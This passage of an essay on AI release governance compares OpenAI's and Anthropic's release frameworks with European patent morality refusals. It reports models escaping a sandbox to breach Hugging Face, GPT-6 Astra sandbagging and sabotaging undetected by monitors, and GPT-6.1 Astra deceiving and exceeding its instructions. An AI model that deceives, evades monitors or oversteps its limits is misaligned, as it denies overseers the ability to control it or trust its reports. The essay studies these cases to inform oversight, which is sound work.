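OpenAI adds an ability to this list only if it can identify a plausible route to severe harm and measure the ability with tests. The harm must be new, meaning that nobody could cause it in the same way without advanced AI, and it must be immediate or impossible to remedy. Showing a plausible route requires much less evidence than the EPO demanded from Greenpeace in the herbicide-resistance case. OpenAI accepts that it may need strong safeguards against "harms that have never been realized".

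The list is narrow in other ways too. OpenAI removed persuasion from it in 2025 because persuasion did not fit the definition of severe harm. It now handles persuasion under other policies, along with bias and the effect of its products on users' emotional well-being. So the company's most formal release procedure leaves out many questions that most people would call ethical.

### From test results to a decision

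The framework sets out these steps for a new model:

1. Staff run automated tests, each with a score, fixed in advance, that suggests the model may have reached a threshold. They use a version of the model that hardly ever refuses requests, to approximate what a determined attacker could get out of it.
2. They submit the results to the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of senior OpenAI staff. The group decides whether the model has reached a threshold or asks for deeper research, such as laboratory studies or tests by outsiders.
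3. If the model has reached a threshold, staff write a second report on how the harm could come about, how well the safeguards work and how much risk remains.
4. The group recommends releasing the model, testing the safeguards further, or changing the safeguards or the terms of release.
5. OpenAI's chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, makes the decision.

The advisory group has little independence from the leadership it advises. OpenAI's leadership appoints its members for one-year terms, decides whether to reappoint them and chooses the chair, who makes the group's final decisions. The leadership can also decide without consulting the group, which has no power to "filibuster". Members of the EPO's Boards of Appeal, by comparison, take no instructions from the office.

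The strongest check comes from OpenAI's board of directors. Its Safety and Security Committee can review decisions and demand reports, and the board may reverse a decision "where necessary". That power helps only if directors learn of a problem in time. Once a company has released a model's parameters for anyone to download, for example, reversing the decision achieves little.

OpenAI decides whether outsiders take part. The company will arrange independent tests if it thinks a release warrants them and suitable testers are available, and the advisory group may ask independent experts for opinions. The framework mentions experts in fields such as biological risk, but it does not require anyone to have training in ethics. Critics of patent examiners' competence have pointed out that patent law does not require such training either.

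*How to design an AI ethics board* (2023), by Jonas Schuett and two co-authors, lists five choices for a company: the board's responsibilities, its legal structure, its members, how it decides and whether its decisions bind the company, and its resources. OpenAI has chosen an internal group whose members management selects and whose advice management may ignore. Under the same scheme, it could have chosen an outside board with a veto, though that board would have needed access to confidential test results and enough knowledge to interpret them.

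### Benefits and remaining risk

OpenAI writes in the framework that advanced models "create significant benefits and also bring new risks", and that it wants to "safely unlock the beneficial uses". The advisory group must decide whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. The evidence it is supposed to use consists of the model's abilities, the associated risks, the effectiveness of the safeguards and the risk that other companies' models already create. It does not include the model's benefits.

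OpenAI's written rule looks similar to the European bar on embryo patents in that it does not use a balancing test. Like that bar, it is meant to keep optimistic forecasts out of the decision, which matters in a company whose staff have strong reasons to believe in their own product.

The difficulty is that OpenAI attaches no probability to the word "sufficiently", and its chief executive's responsibilities include "accepting any residual risks". A decision-maker who expects a model to speed up medicine will probably accept more remaining risk than one who expects a slightly better chatbot. Benefits can therefore affect the decision without appearing in the stated reasons for it. The EPO's examiners, by contrast, wrote down the benefits they weighed in the oncomouse case, so opponents could challenge them.

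OpenAI does publicly argue from benefits. In August 2026, when it was considering a model with unusually strong hacking abilities, it said such models should help defenders find and repair security flaws before attackers exploit them. This may well be true, but an appeal board made Harvard support the same kind of claim with evidence for each type of animal, and the framework has no equivalent step.

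### What competitors have already released

Another developer might release a model with High or Critical abilities and weaker safeguards. If OpenAI can "rigorously confirm" that this has happened, it may lower its own requirements for that ability on three conditions:

- It judges that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
- It publicly acknowledges the change.
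- It keeps its safeguards "more protective" than the other developer's and shares information to support that claim.

The reasoning behind this clause is sound as far as it goes. If terrorists can already use an equally capable model without restrictions, strict limits on OpenAI's model may hinder legitimate biologists without protecting anyone. But every developer can make the same argument about its own small contribution to the risk, and attackers benefit from having several models to choose from, since one may succeed where another fails. The third condition, which is meant to avoid "a race to the bottom on safety", prevents OpenAI from becoming the least careful developer, but how far OpenAI may relax its limits still depends on what that developer does.

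OpenAI measures a model's help with biological weapons against the tools available in 2021, so a model does not drop below the High threshold because competitors have caught up. Competitors affect only how much protection OpenAI requires.

Competitors can also influence OpenAI's decisions without any announcement. The advisory group considers the risk from other companies' models whenever it judges whether safeguards are sufficient. OpenAI must acknowledge a formal adjustment under the clause, but the framework does not require it to explain how much competitors influenced an ordinary decision.

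In the rabbit-skin patent case, the existence of other painkillers counted against the applicant because the new product would add little benefit. OpenAI's clause instead counts the existence of other dangerous models in favour of release, since a new one would add little harm. Both comparisons are reasonable, but if a company considers only added harm, a crowded market will always favour release, even though another model also brings less benefit to customers who already have several good ones.

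Other companies' rules raised the same problem. Meta's *Frontier AI Framework* of February 2025, which OpenAI credits with informing its own criteria, set thresholds by whether a model would uniquely enable a catastrophe, so dangers that existing tools already created counted for less. Google DeepMind warned in that month's version of its *Frontier Safety Framework* that its adoption of safeguards might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. Both companies left it to people inside the company to judge the remaining risk, and neither gave a formula for weighing that risk against benefits.

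### Anthropic's changing policy

Anthropic used to tie its decisions more tightly to fixed levels of model ability. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, Anthropic promised in the first version of its policy, from 2023, to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level. Anthropic also created the post of Responsible Scaling Officer. Under version 2.2, which took effect in May 2025, that officer and the chief executive made the final decisions about thresholds and safeguards.

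In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy. It now publishes a roadmap of safety goals and Risk Reports that, according to Anthropic (2026), quantify the risk across all its deployed models. A later amendment clarified that the company remains free to pause development even when the policy does not require it. Any company already has that freedom, and a promise to pause would be more useful to outsiders because they could hold the company to it.

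Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) reached version 3.4 on 8 July. It opens with recommendations for the whole industry and covers competitors in a separate appendix. Anthropic has amended the policy four times since February, which shows how easily a company can revise its own rules. Some amendments made the rules stricter, and others reworded a threshold. By contrast, the wording of Europe's rule on embryos has stayed the same since 1999, although judges have changed what it means.

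Since April 2026, an amendment has let Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the company's directors and has no financial stake in it, request an external review of a Risk Report. The trust also approves Anthropic's choice of reviewers and receives regular briefings. It can request a review without waiting for Anthropic to have doubts, which addresses part of the problem that made Norway's patent ethics committee ineffective. But the amendment gives the trust no say over whether a model goes on sale.

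Anthropic has been fairly open about the limits of its tests. In 2024 it reported that it had completed one round of evaluations three days late and that some tests had omitted basic techniques for getting the best performance out of a model. It considered the resulting risk minimal. It made a more serious admission about Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. Anthropic determined that the model had not crossed its threshold for automating AI research, but wrote that this was becoming harder to rule out confidently and that its assessments were "more subjective than we would like". Decision-makers still have to make an ethical judgement if they can't tell whether a model has crossed a fixed threshold.

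### GPT-6 Astra: slower development and restricted access

In August 2026 OpenAI had to apply its highest threshold for the first time. It announced that it "cannot rule out" Critical hacking abilities in GPT-6 Astra, which was still in development. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company paused internal activities that fell short of stricter security requirements. OpenAI said it would slow development until it had the right safeguards.

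In July, other OpenAI models had escaped their isolated test environment and broken into parts of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cites this breach and the preliminary findings about Astra as signs of growing risk.

On 1 September, OpenAI concluded in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the model met the Critical threshold. It released the model two days later. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that the broadly available version came with limits on the most powerful hacking tools, and that OpenAI warned the safeguards might interrupt legitimate work, including tasks unrelated to security. OpenAI released most of Astra's abilities but restricted the most dangerous ones, much as Harvard narrowed its patent claim from rodents to mice.

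OpenAI said in its 2025 framework that it expected to update the document before any of its models reached the Critical level. But Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI was still rewriting the framework on 18 August 2026. By then it already suspected that Astra had reached that level. OpenAI strengthened its safeguards before release, with stricter isolation, encrypted copies of the model and monitoring of everything the model did, and it may have regarded this as specifying an adequate standard. However, the people who decided what was adequate had a finished product whose release depended on their decision. The European legislators who barred patents on embryo use had no such product, and the examiners who later applied the bar had not written it.

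OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) gives the evidence for releasing Astra. In a simulation based on more than 54,000 of the company's own programming tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra was also harder to trick into helping with forbidden requests. The overview does not mention lowering standards because of a competitor.

OpenAI disclosed unfavourable findings too. Astra has more control than its predecessor over its chain of thought, the written reasoning a model produces as it works, and is less likely to reveal incriminating information in it. When testers told it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately do badly on a test without being detected, and it sometimes completed sabotage tasks undetected. OpenAI pointed out that it had instructed the model to behave this way, and that overall Astra broke security rules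 less often than its predecessor.

These findings make the favourable ones harder to interpret. Fewer flags may mean that Astra misbehaves less, or that it hides misbehaviour better. OpenAI found no sign that the model was concealing messages in ordinary text, which supports the first explanation but does not establish it. The overview at least gives readers enough figures to debate the question, which the EPO's examiners did not provide for the oncomouse in 1992.

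### GPT-6.1 Astra: a refusal

OpenAI decided not to release its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which was due in October 2026. The company confirmed the decision on 28 September, hours after the Wall Street Journal reported it. According to *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026), OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, explained that the model had shown high levels of deception and had gone beyond what it was asked to do without checking back for directions.

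Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) that the model had fallen short in alignment tests, which examine whether a model behaves as its developers intend. OpenAI therefore withheld the model because of how it behaved, whereas the framework's thresholds measure what a model can do. Gangwar writes in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (2026) that the new version was expected to be much better at handling tasks without human assistance. This ability was the model's main selling point, and it was closely related to the model's main fault, its failure to behave as intended.

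The framework did not clearly require this result. For a model with dangerous abilities, OpenAI must show that it has dealt with every plausible way the model might cause severe harm by itself. It can do so by showing that the model has minimal signs of deception, that human and automated monitors would catch harmful actions, or that the model lacks the access it would need. OpenAI could have tried to rely on monitoring, but that argument would have been weak so soon after it found that GPT-6 Astra could sometimes evade its monitors. In its overview of that model, OpenAI also called alignment "the primary lever" against misbehaviour. These points may explain the refusal, though OpenAI has not explained it in these terms.

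The refusal also harmed customers less than it might have. They had been able to use GPT-6 Astra for less than four weeks, so they lost only the improvement from one version to the next. OpenAI still gave up an early lead over its competitors. Because the company had an interest in sales, its decision is good evidence that its tests can stop a release.

It is less clear who made the decision. Under the framework, it belonged to the chief executive, Sam Altman, or someone he had designated. Jain explained the decision, but that does not show whether she made it or what the advisory group had recommended.

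OpenAI's publication rules cover major deployments. For GPT-6 Astra, the company published a long system card, a document describing a model's tests and safeguards, and kept adding to it after release (OpenAI, 2026). The framework requires nothing similar for a model that stays inside the company, so unless OpenAI chooses to publish the results, outsiders cannot tell how far GPT-6.1 Astra fell short, or whether GPT-6 Astra would have passed the same tests. The EPO, by contrast, normally explains only its refusals.

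In November OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, as Zvi Mowshowitz noted in his weekly AI newsletter (*AI #195*, 2026). The name alone does not show whether this was a corrected version of the shelved model or a separately trained one. For customers, the refusal meant only a short delay. The same month, OpenAI said in *Managing frontier AI risk* that stricter requirements were slowing its releases. It described a series of protections, starting with isolated environments during research, followed by alignment tests and monitoring for internal use, and then safeguards for the public.

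Testing before internal use matters because a model can do harm without reaching a customer, as the Hugging Face breach showed. Refusing to release GPT-6.1 Astra did not settle whether OpenAI's staff could use it. Jain said the company wanted development to be safe whether a model was inside the company or with users.

### Anthropic's risk report and METR's review

Anthropic's most closely examined decision document of 2026 was a Risk Report covering a group of models. In it, the company claimed that as of July the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, meaning models pursuing aims their developers did not intend, was low. METR, a non-profit that tests advanced AI models, assessed that claim in October in *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026).

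METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right about the risk, mainly because it judged that the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe. It gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect it if the risk were higher.

The argument that a model is safe because its abilities are limited becomes harder to defend as models become more capable. Anthropic had already admitted in February that it was finding it harder to rule out dangerous abilities. If the company relies on this argument for one model, it will need a different one for that model's successors, and METR's review suggests that it did not yet have a convincing one.

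METR also saw material that Anthropic had left out of the public version, including examples that led it to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A company can have good reasons to withhold such examples, since describing what monitors miss could help someone evade them. But these omissions made the public case look better than the full one, and readers of the public report could not have known that. The weakness in monitoring is especially important because, as models improve, their limited ability will no longer be a sufficient safeguard, and monitoring is one of the protections that would have to replace it.

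In a patent opposition, Anthropic's critics could have read nearly the whole file and argued before a panel that had to answer them. METR had no power to stop or restrict a model, but it had access to confidential evidence and published a critical conclusion. Anthropic deserves some credit for allowing both. Greenpeace, by contrast, had a formal right to challenge the herbicide-resistance patent but little data about the plants.

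### Criticism from inside the companies

Some of the sharpest criticism came from employees. David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had left by early October 2026 and called the company's culture "broken" (Digital Market Reports, *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns*, 2026). OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slowed down when necessary. Robinson's criticism is hard to dismiss because he had worked on the documents outsiders use to judge OpenAI's releases. But it concerns the company's culture in general and does not identify a model that OpenAI should have withheld. OpenAI's decision on GPT-6.1 Astra, made shortly before its reply, gave that reply some support.

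In September, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. He warned that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #81* (2026). Other staff with the same evidence have stayed, so resignations alone cannot show which company's decisions were wrong.

OpenAI and the press also disagree about who now does the work the advisory group relies on. The Financial Times reported that in July OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI says the team still exists (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). The disagreement may be partly about whether a team whose members have moved counts as disbanded. It matters because the advisory group mostly judges reports that other employees write, and if those reports are weak, it will miss problems however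 careful its members are.

OpenAI employees can report suspected breaches of the company's framework and ask for a summary of a model's test results and of the advisory group's recommendation. Anthropic also has a procedure for reporting breaches, which it expanded in 2026 to let staff make informal inquiries. Employees can therefore learn things that the public cannot, which may be why so much of what is known about these decisions comes from resignations and leaks.

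### How often companies refuse, delay or restrict

In 2026, OpenAI slowed work on GPT-6 Astra, restricted the model's hacking tools and refused to release GPT-6.1 Astra. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported in August that both OpenAI and Anthropic were giving some models to selected partners first and slowing some releases, and that OpenAI had paused some work. Anthropic maintained that its safeguards prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might require such a pause. Axios added that neither company was stopping.

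These cases are not enough to calculate how often the companies decide against releasing a model. OpenAI has to keep internal records of the advisory group's decisions and reasons, but the framework does not require it to publish how many models the group has considered, how often it advised against release, how often the chief executive disagreed, or how often the board reversed a decision. The one clear refusal became public because of a newspaper report about a model with a planned release date. If staff abandoned a model earlier, after poor test results, the public might never have heard of it.

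Even with complete records, refusals would be hard to count, because OpenAI's advisory group can ask for more tests or better safeguards, and a developer can retrain a model and resubmit it. If GPT-6.2 Astra was a repaired version of GPT-6.1, one could count a refusal followed by a release, or a single delayed release. Patent statistics have the same ambiguity when an applicant narrows a claim to avoid a refusal, but both the original and amended claims are on file.

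## Why refusals are rare, and what a low refusal rate shows

Nobody outside the EPO can say how many applications it has refused on moral grounds under Article 53(a). In 2019 its public register did not record the ground for a refusal, so outsiders could search for moral refusals only in Boards of Appeal decisions. Mathys & Squire's *Application of Article 53(a) EPC* (2021) describes the exclusion as rarely applied, and Acosta writes that few applications fail for moral or political reasons, but neither gives a number.

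### What the published figures cover

The EPO's case law digest describes four decisions against claims involving human embryos and one against the human-pig chimeras. The decision on the rabbit-skin painkiller brings the total to six. Cases that ended before an appeal are harder to find. WIPO's *Bioethics and Patent Law* (2006) describes one from 1992, the year of the oncomouse grant. The drug company Upjohn had given a mouse a gene that made it lose its hair, to test baldness treatments and ways of producing wool. The EPO applied the same balancing test as in the oncomouse case, but this time found against the applicant.

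According to the European Patent Office's *Quality Report 2025*, applicants appeal about 8% of refusals, and these appeals concern 0.2% of all applications. These figures imply that the EPO refuses about 2.5% of applications on all grounds combined. Applicants may appeal moral refusals at a different rate, because a company with a valuable invention has more reason to appeal. The six appeals therefore give a minimum number of moral refusals but cannot be used to estimate the total.

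The political scientist Ingrid Schneider, in *Dissenting Opinion on Stem Cell Report*, criticised the lack of data after she had served on an expert group that advised the European Commission on biotechnology patents. The EPO had declined to tell the group how many applications involving human embryonic stem cells were pending. Schneider compared three other counts:

- A database search by classification code and keywords found 1,019 European applications and 157 granted patents between 1986 and 2014.
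- Ruth Tippe, who examined the patents by hand, found only 68 grants between 1996 and 2015.
- EPO staff, also sorting by hand, counted a peak of about 100 European applications a year in 2011 and 2012. The database had 131 for 2012.

The majority of the group removed the EPO's figures from the final report because all the statistics were inexact. The group could instead have printed them with an explanation of how each was made. A bigger problem is that none of the three sets of figures counted refusals. The database figures give about 15 grants for every 100 applications, but the EPO did not refuse all of the other 85. Many were still pending because the EPO had delayed its decisions while the law was uncertain.

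Chinese figures can be misread in the same way. *From strict moral standards to ethical neutrality* reports that inventors had filed 9,292 applications on human embryonic stem cells in China by June 2019 and that only 246 were "effectively licensed", which seems to mean granted and still in force. The article attributes the gap to China's strict rules. But some of the other 9,046 applications must have failed for reasons unrelated to morality, lapsed or still been waiting for a decision, so the gap does not measure the effect of the morality bar.

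Even counting refusals on all grounds, the refusal rate is a poor measure of how often examiners stop a patent. Lazaridis and van Pottelsberghe de la Potterie (2007), in *The rigour of EPO's patentability criteria*, found that the EPO refused about 5% of applications, while applicants withdrew 30% to 35%. They calculated that examiners' work induced up to 54% of these withdrawals. Refusals and induced withdrawals together made up as much as 23% of all applications, more than four times the refusal rate. Intellectual Property Watch's *European Patent Office Patent Applications Slow As Rejections Rise* (2009) similarly reported that about 22% of applicants in 2008 gave up after a first opinion from the EPO.

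The EPO's refusal rate has fallen since 2022, while withdrawals during examination have risen correspondingly. The EPO warns that its grant rate, 57.8% for applications filed up to the end of 2019, "is not, and cannot be, an indicator of a patent office's quality", because the rate depends partly on which applications it receives and how applicants pursue them.

### Seven possible causes

The cases suggest seven reasons why moral refusals are rare. In the table, evidence is direct if the decision-makers gave the reason themselves or the file shows it.

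| Possible cause | Supporting case | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Offices read the exclusion narrowly | Train-derailment device in Spain | Direct: two examiners objected morally but felt they had to grant |
| Objectors must meet a high standard of proof | Herbicide-resistant plants | Direct: the board gave this reason |
| One acceptable use is enough | Drug for putting animals down | Direct: the board gave this reason |
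| Applicants narrow their claims | Oncomouse | Direct: the file shows each change |
| Offices defer to regulators | Herbicide-resistant plants | Direct: the board gave this reason |
| Applicants withdraw or never file | Chicken with a growth hormone gene | Direct for the withdrawal, inferred for a moral motive |
| The office's purpose and fees favour grants | Norwegian salmon | Inferred from incentives and from the outcome |

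A narrow reading of the morality rule can reduce refusals even if the inventions stay the same. Acosta cites a 2005 appeal decision that experiments done while developing an invention are not part of its exploitation, so any animal suffering they cause does not count. Schneider gives an example that affected more applications, the EPO's 2008 cutoff for stem cell patents. The EPO based the cutoff on one scientific paper describing a method that does not harm embryos. Schneider objects that the paper relies on a single cell line that other researchers cannot obtain. An applicant could answer that the embryo bar depends only on whether a harmless method existed, even if laboratories did not use it. Several hundred pending applications depended on whether the EPO accepted that paper.

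Claim narrowing is well documented, and it turns possible refusals into grants. Wilkie's *'Onco-mouse' spreads confusion in patent office* reports that officials told Harvard to redraft its patent when the 1995 oncomouse hearing ended without a decision. Schneider's tentative search for patents on CRISPR, a gene-editing technique, found more than 150 European applications and 50 grants. Some of the granted patents contain the words "not for human germ line". Statistics would count these as ordinary grants, although their owners gave up a use that European law bars from patenting.

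The European Patent Office (EPO) encourages such changes. Its *4.1 Matter contrary to "ordre public" or morality* lets applicants whose claims are partly objectionable amend them at the search stage. In 2025 the EPO also encouraged examiners to contact applicants early and suggest amendments that could lead to a grant, so that it would refuse fewer applications containing something patentable.

Examiners defer to later opposition and appeal as well as to regulators. The European Patent Office's *Decisions of the Examining and Opposition Divisions* (1992) introduced the oncomouse grant with an assurance that the patent would be "carefully scrutinised further" in opposition and appeal. This further scrutiny took place because seventeen opponents came forward. In 2025, outsiders opposed only 2.1% of granted patents, and 0.5% in digital technology. The European Patent Office has also told examiners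 that it "has not been vested with the task" of considering the economic effects of patents in particular fields, which leaves economic harm to other authorities.

The evidence about applicants who give up is much weaker. The Independent mentioned a withdrawn application for a chicken with a gene for cow growth hormone. The applicant may have feared a moral objection, but applicants also withdraw because somebody else had the idea first or the product has no market.

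Other applicants may stop even earlier. The Patent Cooperation Treaty lets them use one international application to seek patents in many countries. According to the European Patent Office's *4.1 Matter contrary to public order or morality*, the EPO generally does not search or examine immoral subject matter at this international stage, so an applicant who then drops the application leaves no refusal on record. Thambisetty's suggestion that early English inventors did not seek clearly unacceptable patents is plausible but hard to test, because inventors who never apply leave no record.

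The argument about purpose and fees comes mainly from Drahos. The Norwegian office's decision to grant the salmon patent against its ethics committee's advice fits his argument, but the office also had a legal reason, its demand for proof. None of the cases contains evidence that fees influenced a moral decision. The EPO's targets give examiners reasons both to grant and to refuse. The EPO wants the boards to overturn fewer of its refusals, and its auditors treat overly strict objections in search opinions as errors. But the auditors also look for patents that examiners should not have granted. In 2025 they found problems that could affect validity in about 11% of the grants they checked.

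Refusals may also be rare simply because few people invent anything immoral enough to fall under Article 53(a). If so, an office could apply the rule perfectly and still refuse almost nothing. The causes with the best evidence are those that boards wrote into their decisions: the standard of proof, the rule on acceptable uses and deference to regulators. These would keep refusals rare even in an office with no financial interest in granting patents. But this evidence does not show how many refusals each cause prevented, and withdrawals could have prevented more than any of them.

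### Two offices with the same refusal rate

Some of these causes mean that the exclusion is working and others mean that it is failing, and the refusal rate is little help in telling which. In an invented example, two patent offices each serve inventors who have made 1,000 inventions in total, ten of them objectionable. Both offices grant patents on all 990 harmless inventions.

| | First office | Second office |
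|---|---|---|
| Objectionable inventions never filed | 8 | 0 |
| Narrowed until harmless, then granted | 1 | 0 |
| Refused | 1 | 1 |
| Granted with the objectionable part | 0 | 9 |
| Applications received | 992 | 1,000 |
| Refusal rate | 0.101% | 0.100% |

In the first office's country, inventors with objectionable inventions know the rule and mostly do not apply. The second office misses nine of its ten objectionable applications. Their refusal rates make the offices look equally strict, but the first has made no harmful grants and the second has made nine. Even the first office has not prevented all harm, because the eight inventors who never applied can still use their inventions without patents.

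Records of why applications were amended or withdrawn would help to tell the offices apart. The first office would have a file in which an examiner raised a moral objection and the applicant then narrowed the claim. The EPO may already have some of this information. Since 2023 an internal dashboard has let examiners compare how often they and their colleagues raise objections under various articles of the Convention. If Article 53(a) is among them, the EPO could publish the number of moral objections and what happened to each application. Those figures would still leave out the eight inventions for which nobody filed an application, and only a survey of inventors and their attorneys could find them.

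If opponents or courts later attacked some of the second office's nine bad patents, any reversals would be evidence about that office. The EPO already analyses reversals to help train examiners. From its 1,193 opposition decisions in the first five months of 2025, it picked out 224 that revoked a patent whose owner was still defending it more or less as granted, and studied the grounds. It could report any moral grounds separately. But an absence of reversals is also ambiguous, because it may mean only that nobody had the time or money to object.

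An audit of granted patents does not depend on objectors, but a small random sample can easily miss rare mistakes. The second office has granted 999 patents, nine of them harmful. If auditors picked 100 at random, they would have about a 39% chance of missing all nine. They would need to check about 280 to have a 95% chance of finding at least one. They would need fewer checks if they concentrated on sensitive fields and added a small random sample from the rest, in case the office has misjudged which fields are sensitive.

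The auditors would also need their own view of what is objectionable. If the second office granted the nine patents because it read the exclusion too narrowly, auditors who used the same reading would approve all nine. The EPO's reported audit findings do not help with this question, because they concern technical matters such as novelty, clarity and content improperly added after filing.

### A release board that almost never says no

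The same reasoning applies to a release board at an AI company. Suppose the board has approved all 20 models it reviewed. That record could mean that developers know the board's standards and abandon or retrain unsafe models before the review, as the inventors in the first office's country did. It could also mean that the board is approving models it should stop.

The small number of models makes the rate even less informative. If each model independently had a one-in-ten chance of refusal, the board would still approve 20 in a row about 12% of the time. Patent offices decide thousands of cases a year, so chance affects their overall refusal rates less, though it still affects the rate of moral refusals because those are so rare.

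To find out which kind of board it is, an outsider would need records similar to those that distinguish the two offices:

- **Models that never reached the board.** The company would list those it abandoned or delayed on safety grounds, with the test results that led to the decision. A model it dropped for cost or poor performance would not count.
- **Changes before release.** The board would record its original objection, the change it asked for and the results of new tests. OpenAI's restrictions on GPT-6 Astra's hacking tools would appear here, although a count of refusals would miss them.
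- **Reversals after release.** These would include models that the company withdrew or restricted later, and serious incidents that the board had not expected.
- **Audits of approved models.** Outside testers would examine some models that the board had considered easy as well as those it had debated, and would apply their own standard of acceptable risk.

Records of changes need the most careful reading, because a retrained model is harder to check than an amended claim. The developer may have removed the dangerous behaviour, or may have taught the model to behave well only in the test it had failed. An auditor would therefore need tests the developer had not seen.

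A board may refuse more models than another without being stricter, because its developers submit worse models or submit them earlier, expecting the board to find the faults. If the company then paid more attention to safety during training, refusals would fall, and someone who judged the board by its refusal rate would wrongly conclude that it had become more lenient.

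## Which lessons carry over to AI release boards

A company can sensibly copy a patent office's methods only where the reasons for them also apply to the company. Some of those reasons do not apply, because releasing a model has different consequences from granting a patent, and because the people who decide on a release work for the company that wants it.

### Patent grants and model releases compared

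When the EPO refuses a patent, anyone may still make the invention, so the public loses little even if the refusal was a mistake. If a release board wrongly refuses a model, users lose all of its benefits until a competitor offers something similar. Mistaken approvals also do more harm, because people can start misusing a model on the day it comes out, whereas the EPO can expect a regulator to examine a risky drug or crop after the grant. A release board therefore needs better evidence of both harm and benefit than a patent office does.

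The EPO is also a public body that must give reasons for a refusal and let outsiders oppose a grant. A release board belongs to the company that wants to sell the model, so in effect the applicant examines its own application, and outsiders who object have no right to a hearing.

Unlike a patent claim, a general-purpose model has no defined limits. The same model can tutor a child, write software and look for security flaws. The EPO's rule on acceptable uses would allow every such model, while a rule against any harmful use would block them all. A board therefore has to look at particular abilities and who would have access to them.

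The EPO can undo a mistaken grant by revoking the patent. A company that runs a model on its own computers can withdraw it almost as completely. In June 2026 Anthropic shut off its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, on the day the US government restricted them, as Kahn (2026) reported in Fortune. But if a company publishes a model's parameters, the numbers that make up the trained model, other people can keep copies for good.

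### Which laws can stop a release

In the herbicide-resistance case, the EPO could leave environmental risk to regulators because the patent's owners needed approval before planting the crop. A release board could likewise leave risk to regulators only if some authority had to approve the model before release. As of December 2026, neither the European Union's AI Act nor the state laws in California and New York require such approval.

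The AI Act comes closest. Under its *Article 93*, the European Commission may ask a company to reduce a model's risks, restrict its sale, withdraw it or recall it. The Commission's enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026 and include fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover. The Commission says it prefers to start with technical discussions with companies and may use its formal powers if these are not enough. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes the unit that supervises the riskiest models as small and cites a recommendation that the office have at least 160 staff for this work by 2030.

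Companies can show that they comply with the Act by following a voluntary code of practice. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed it, but Meta has not. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the code's rules for the most advanced models. A company that signs may proceed with a model only if it has determined that the risks are acceptable. It must send its reasons to the Commission's AI Office by the time the model goes on sale, so the office has no fixed period to study them before the public gets access.

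*California SB 53* (2025) requires large developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it. They must also publish a summary of their risk assessments by the time they release a new model. A company that broke its own promise not to release a dangerous model would break the law, but the company decides what to promise. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is less than 0.2% of a large developer's annual revenue, because the law defines large developers as those with annual revenue above $500 million.

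New York's legislators passed a ban on releasing models that create "an unreasonable risk of critical harm". Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) reports that they removed the ban in March 2026, along with a required yearly audit. The weakened law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

Both state laws cover only models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Kaplan (2026) disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 used fewer, including some of the most capable models available. California's reporting duty may therefore not apply to those models. The EU presumes that a model is among the riskiest at 10^25 operations, a tenth of the state threshold.

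The US government has used export controls instead. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed an export licence before any foreigner could use Fable 5 or Mythos 5, a step that Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls unprecedented. Anthropic withdrew both models for everyone, and the government lifted the controls on 30 June. A presidential order issued that month asks companies to let officials examine new models for up to 30 days before release. The order is voluntary and gives the government no authority to block a launch, according to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026). The administration has since written a testing framework but has not published it. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) calls the result a "de facto" licensing system, but a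 company can hardly tell the public to rely on unpublished rules.

A release board can still defer to other authorities about some uses. If a model helps a chemist design a drug, a medicines regulator will examine the drug, but nobody examines the plans of a criminal who uses the same model. For a model that stays on the company's computers, a board might also rely a little on the Commission's power to order a withdrawal, though that power has very little effect once the parameters are public.

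### Fix some bars in advance

A fixed rule, like Europe's bar on embryo patents, keeps hopeful forecasts out of the decision. This matters for a release board because it hears such forecasts from its own colleagues. Under the EU code, companies define measurable levels of ability for the main risks, including at least one that the model has not yet reached. They also add a safety margin because tests can understate what a model can do.

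A company can change its own release threshold when a valuable model reaches it. OpenAI was revising its framework as GPT-6 Astra approached the highest threshold. California's law requires a company to publish and justify such a change within 30 days, but the model may already be on sale by then. The EPO avoids a similar problem by judging an invention as of its filing or priority date. A company could likewise judge each model under the rules in force when its training began, and apply later changes only if they were stricter.

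With that addition, the lesson carries over for the few harms so grave that no benefit would justify them. A long list would be a mistake, because the embryo bar had to be reinterpreted repeatedly within twenty years, and AI abilities change much faster than stem cell research did.

### Let someone else check the benefits

The EPO at first took Harvard's word about the oncomouse's benefits but later asked for evidence. A product team should likewise have to support its forecast of a new model's benefits with evidence.

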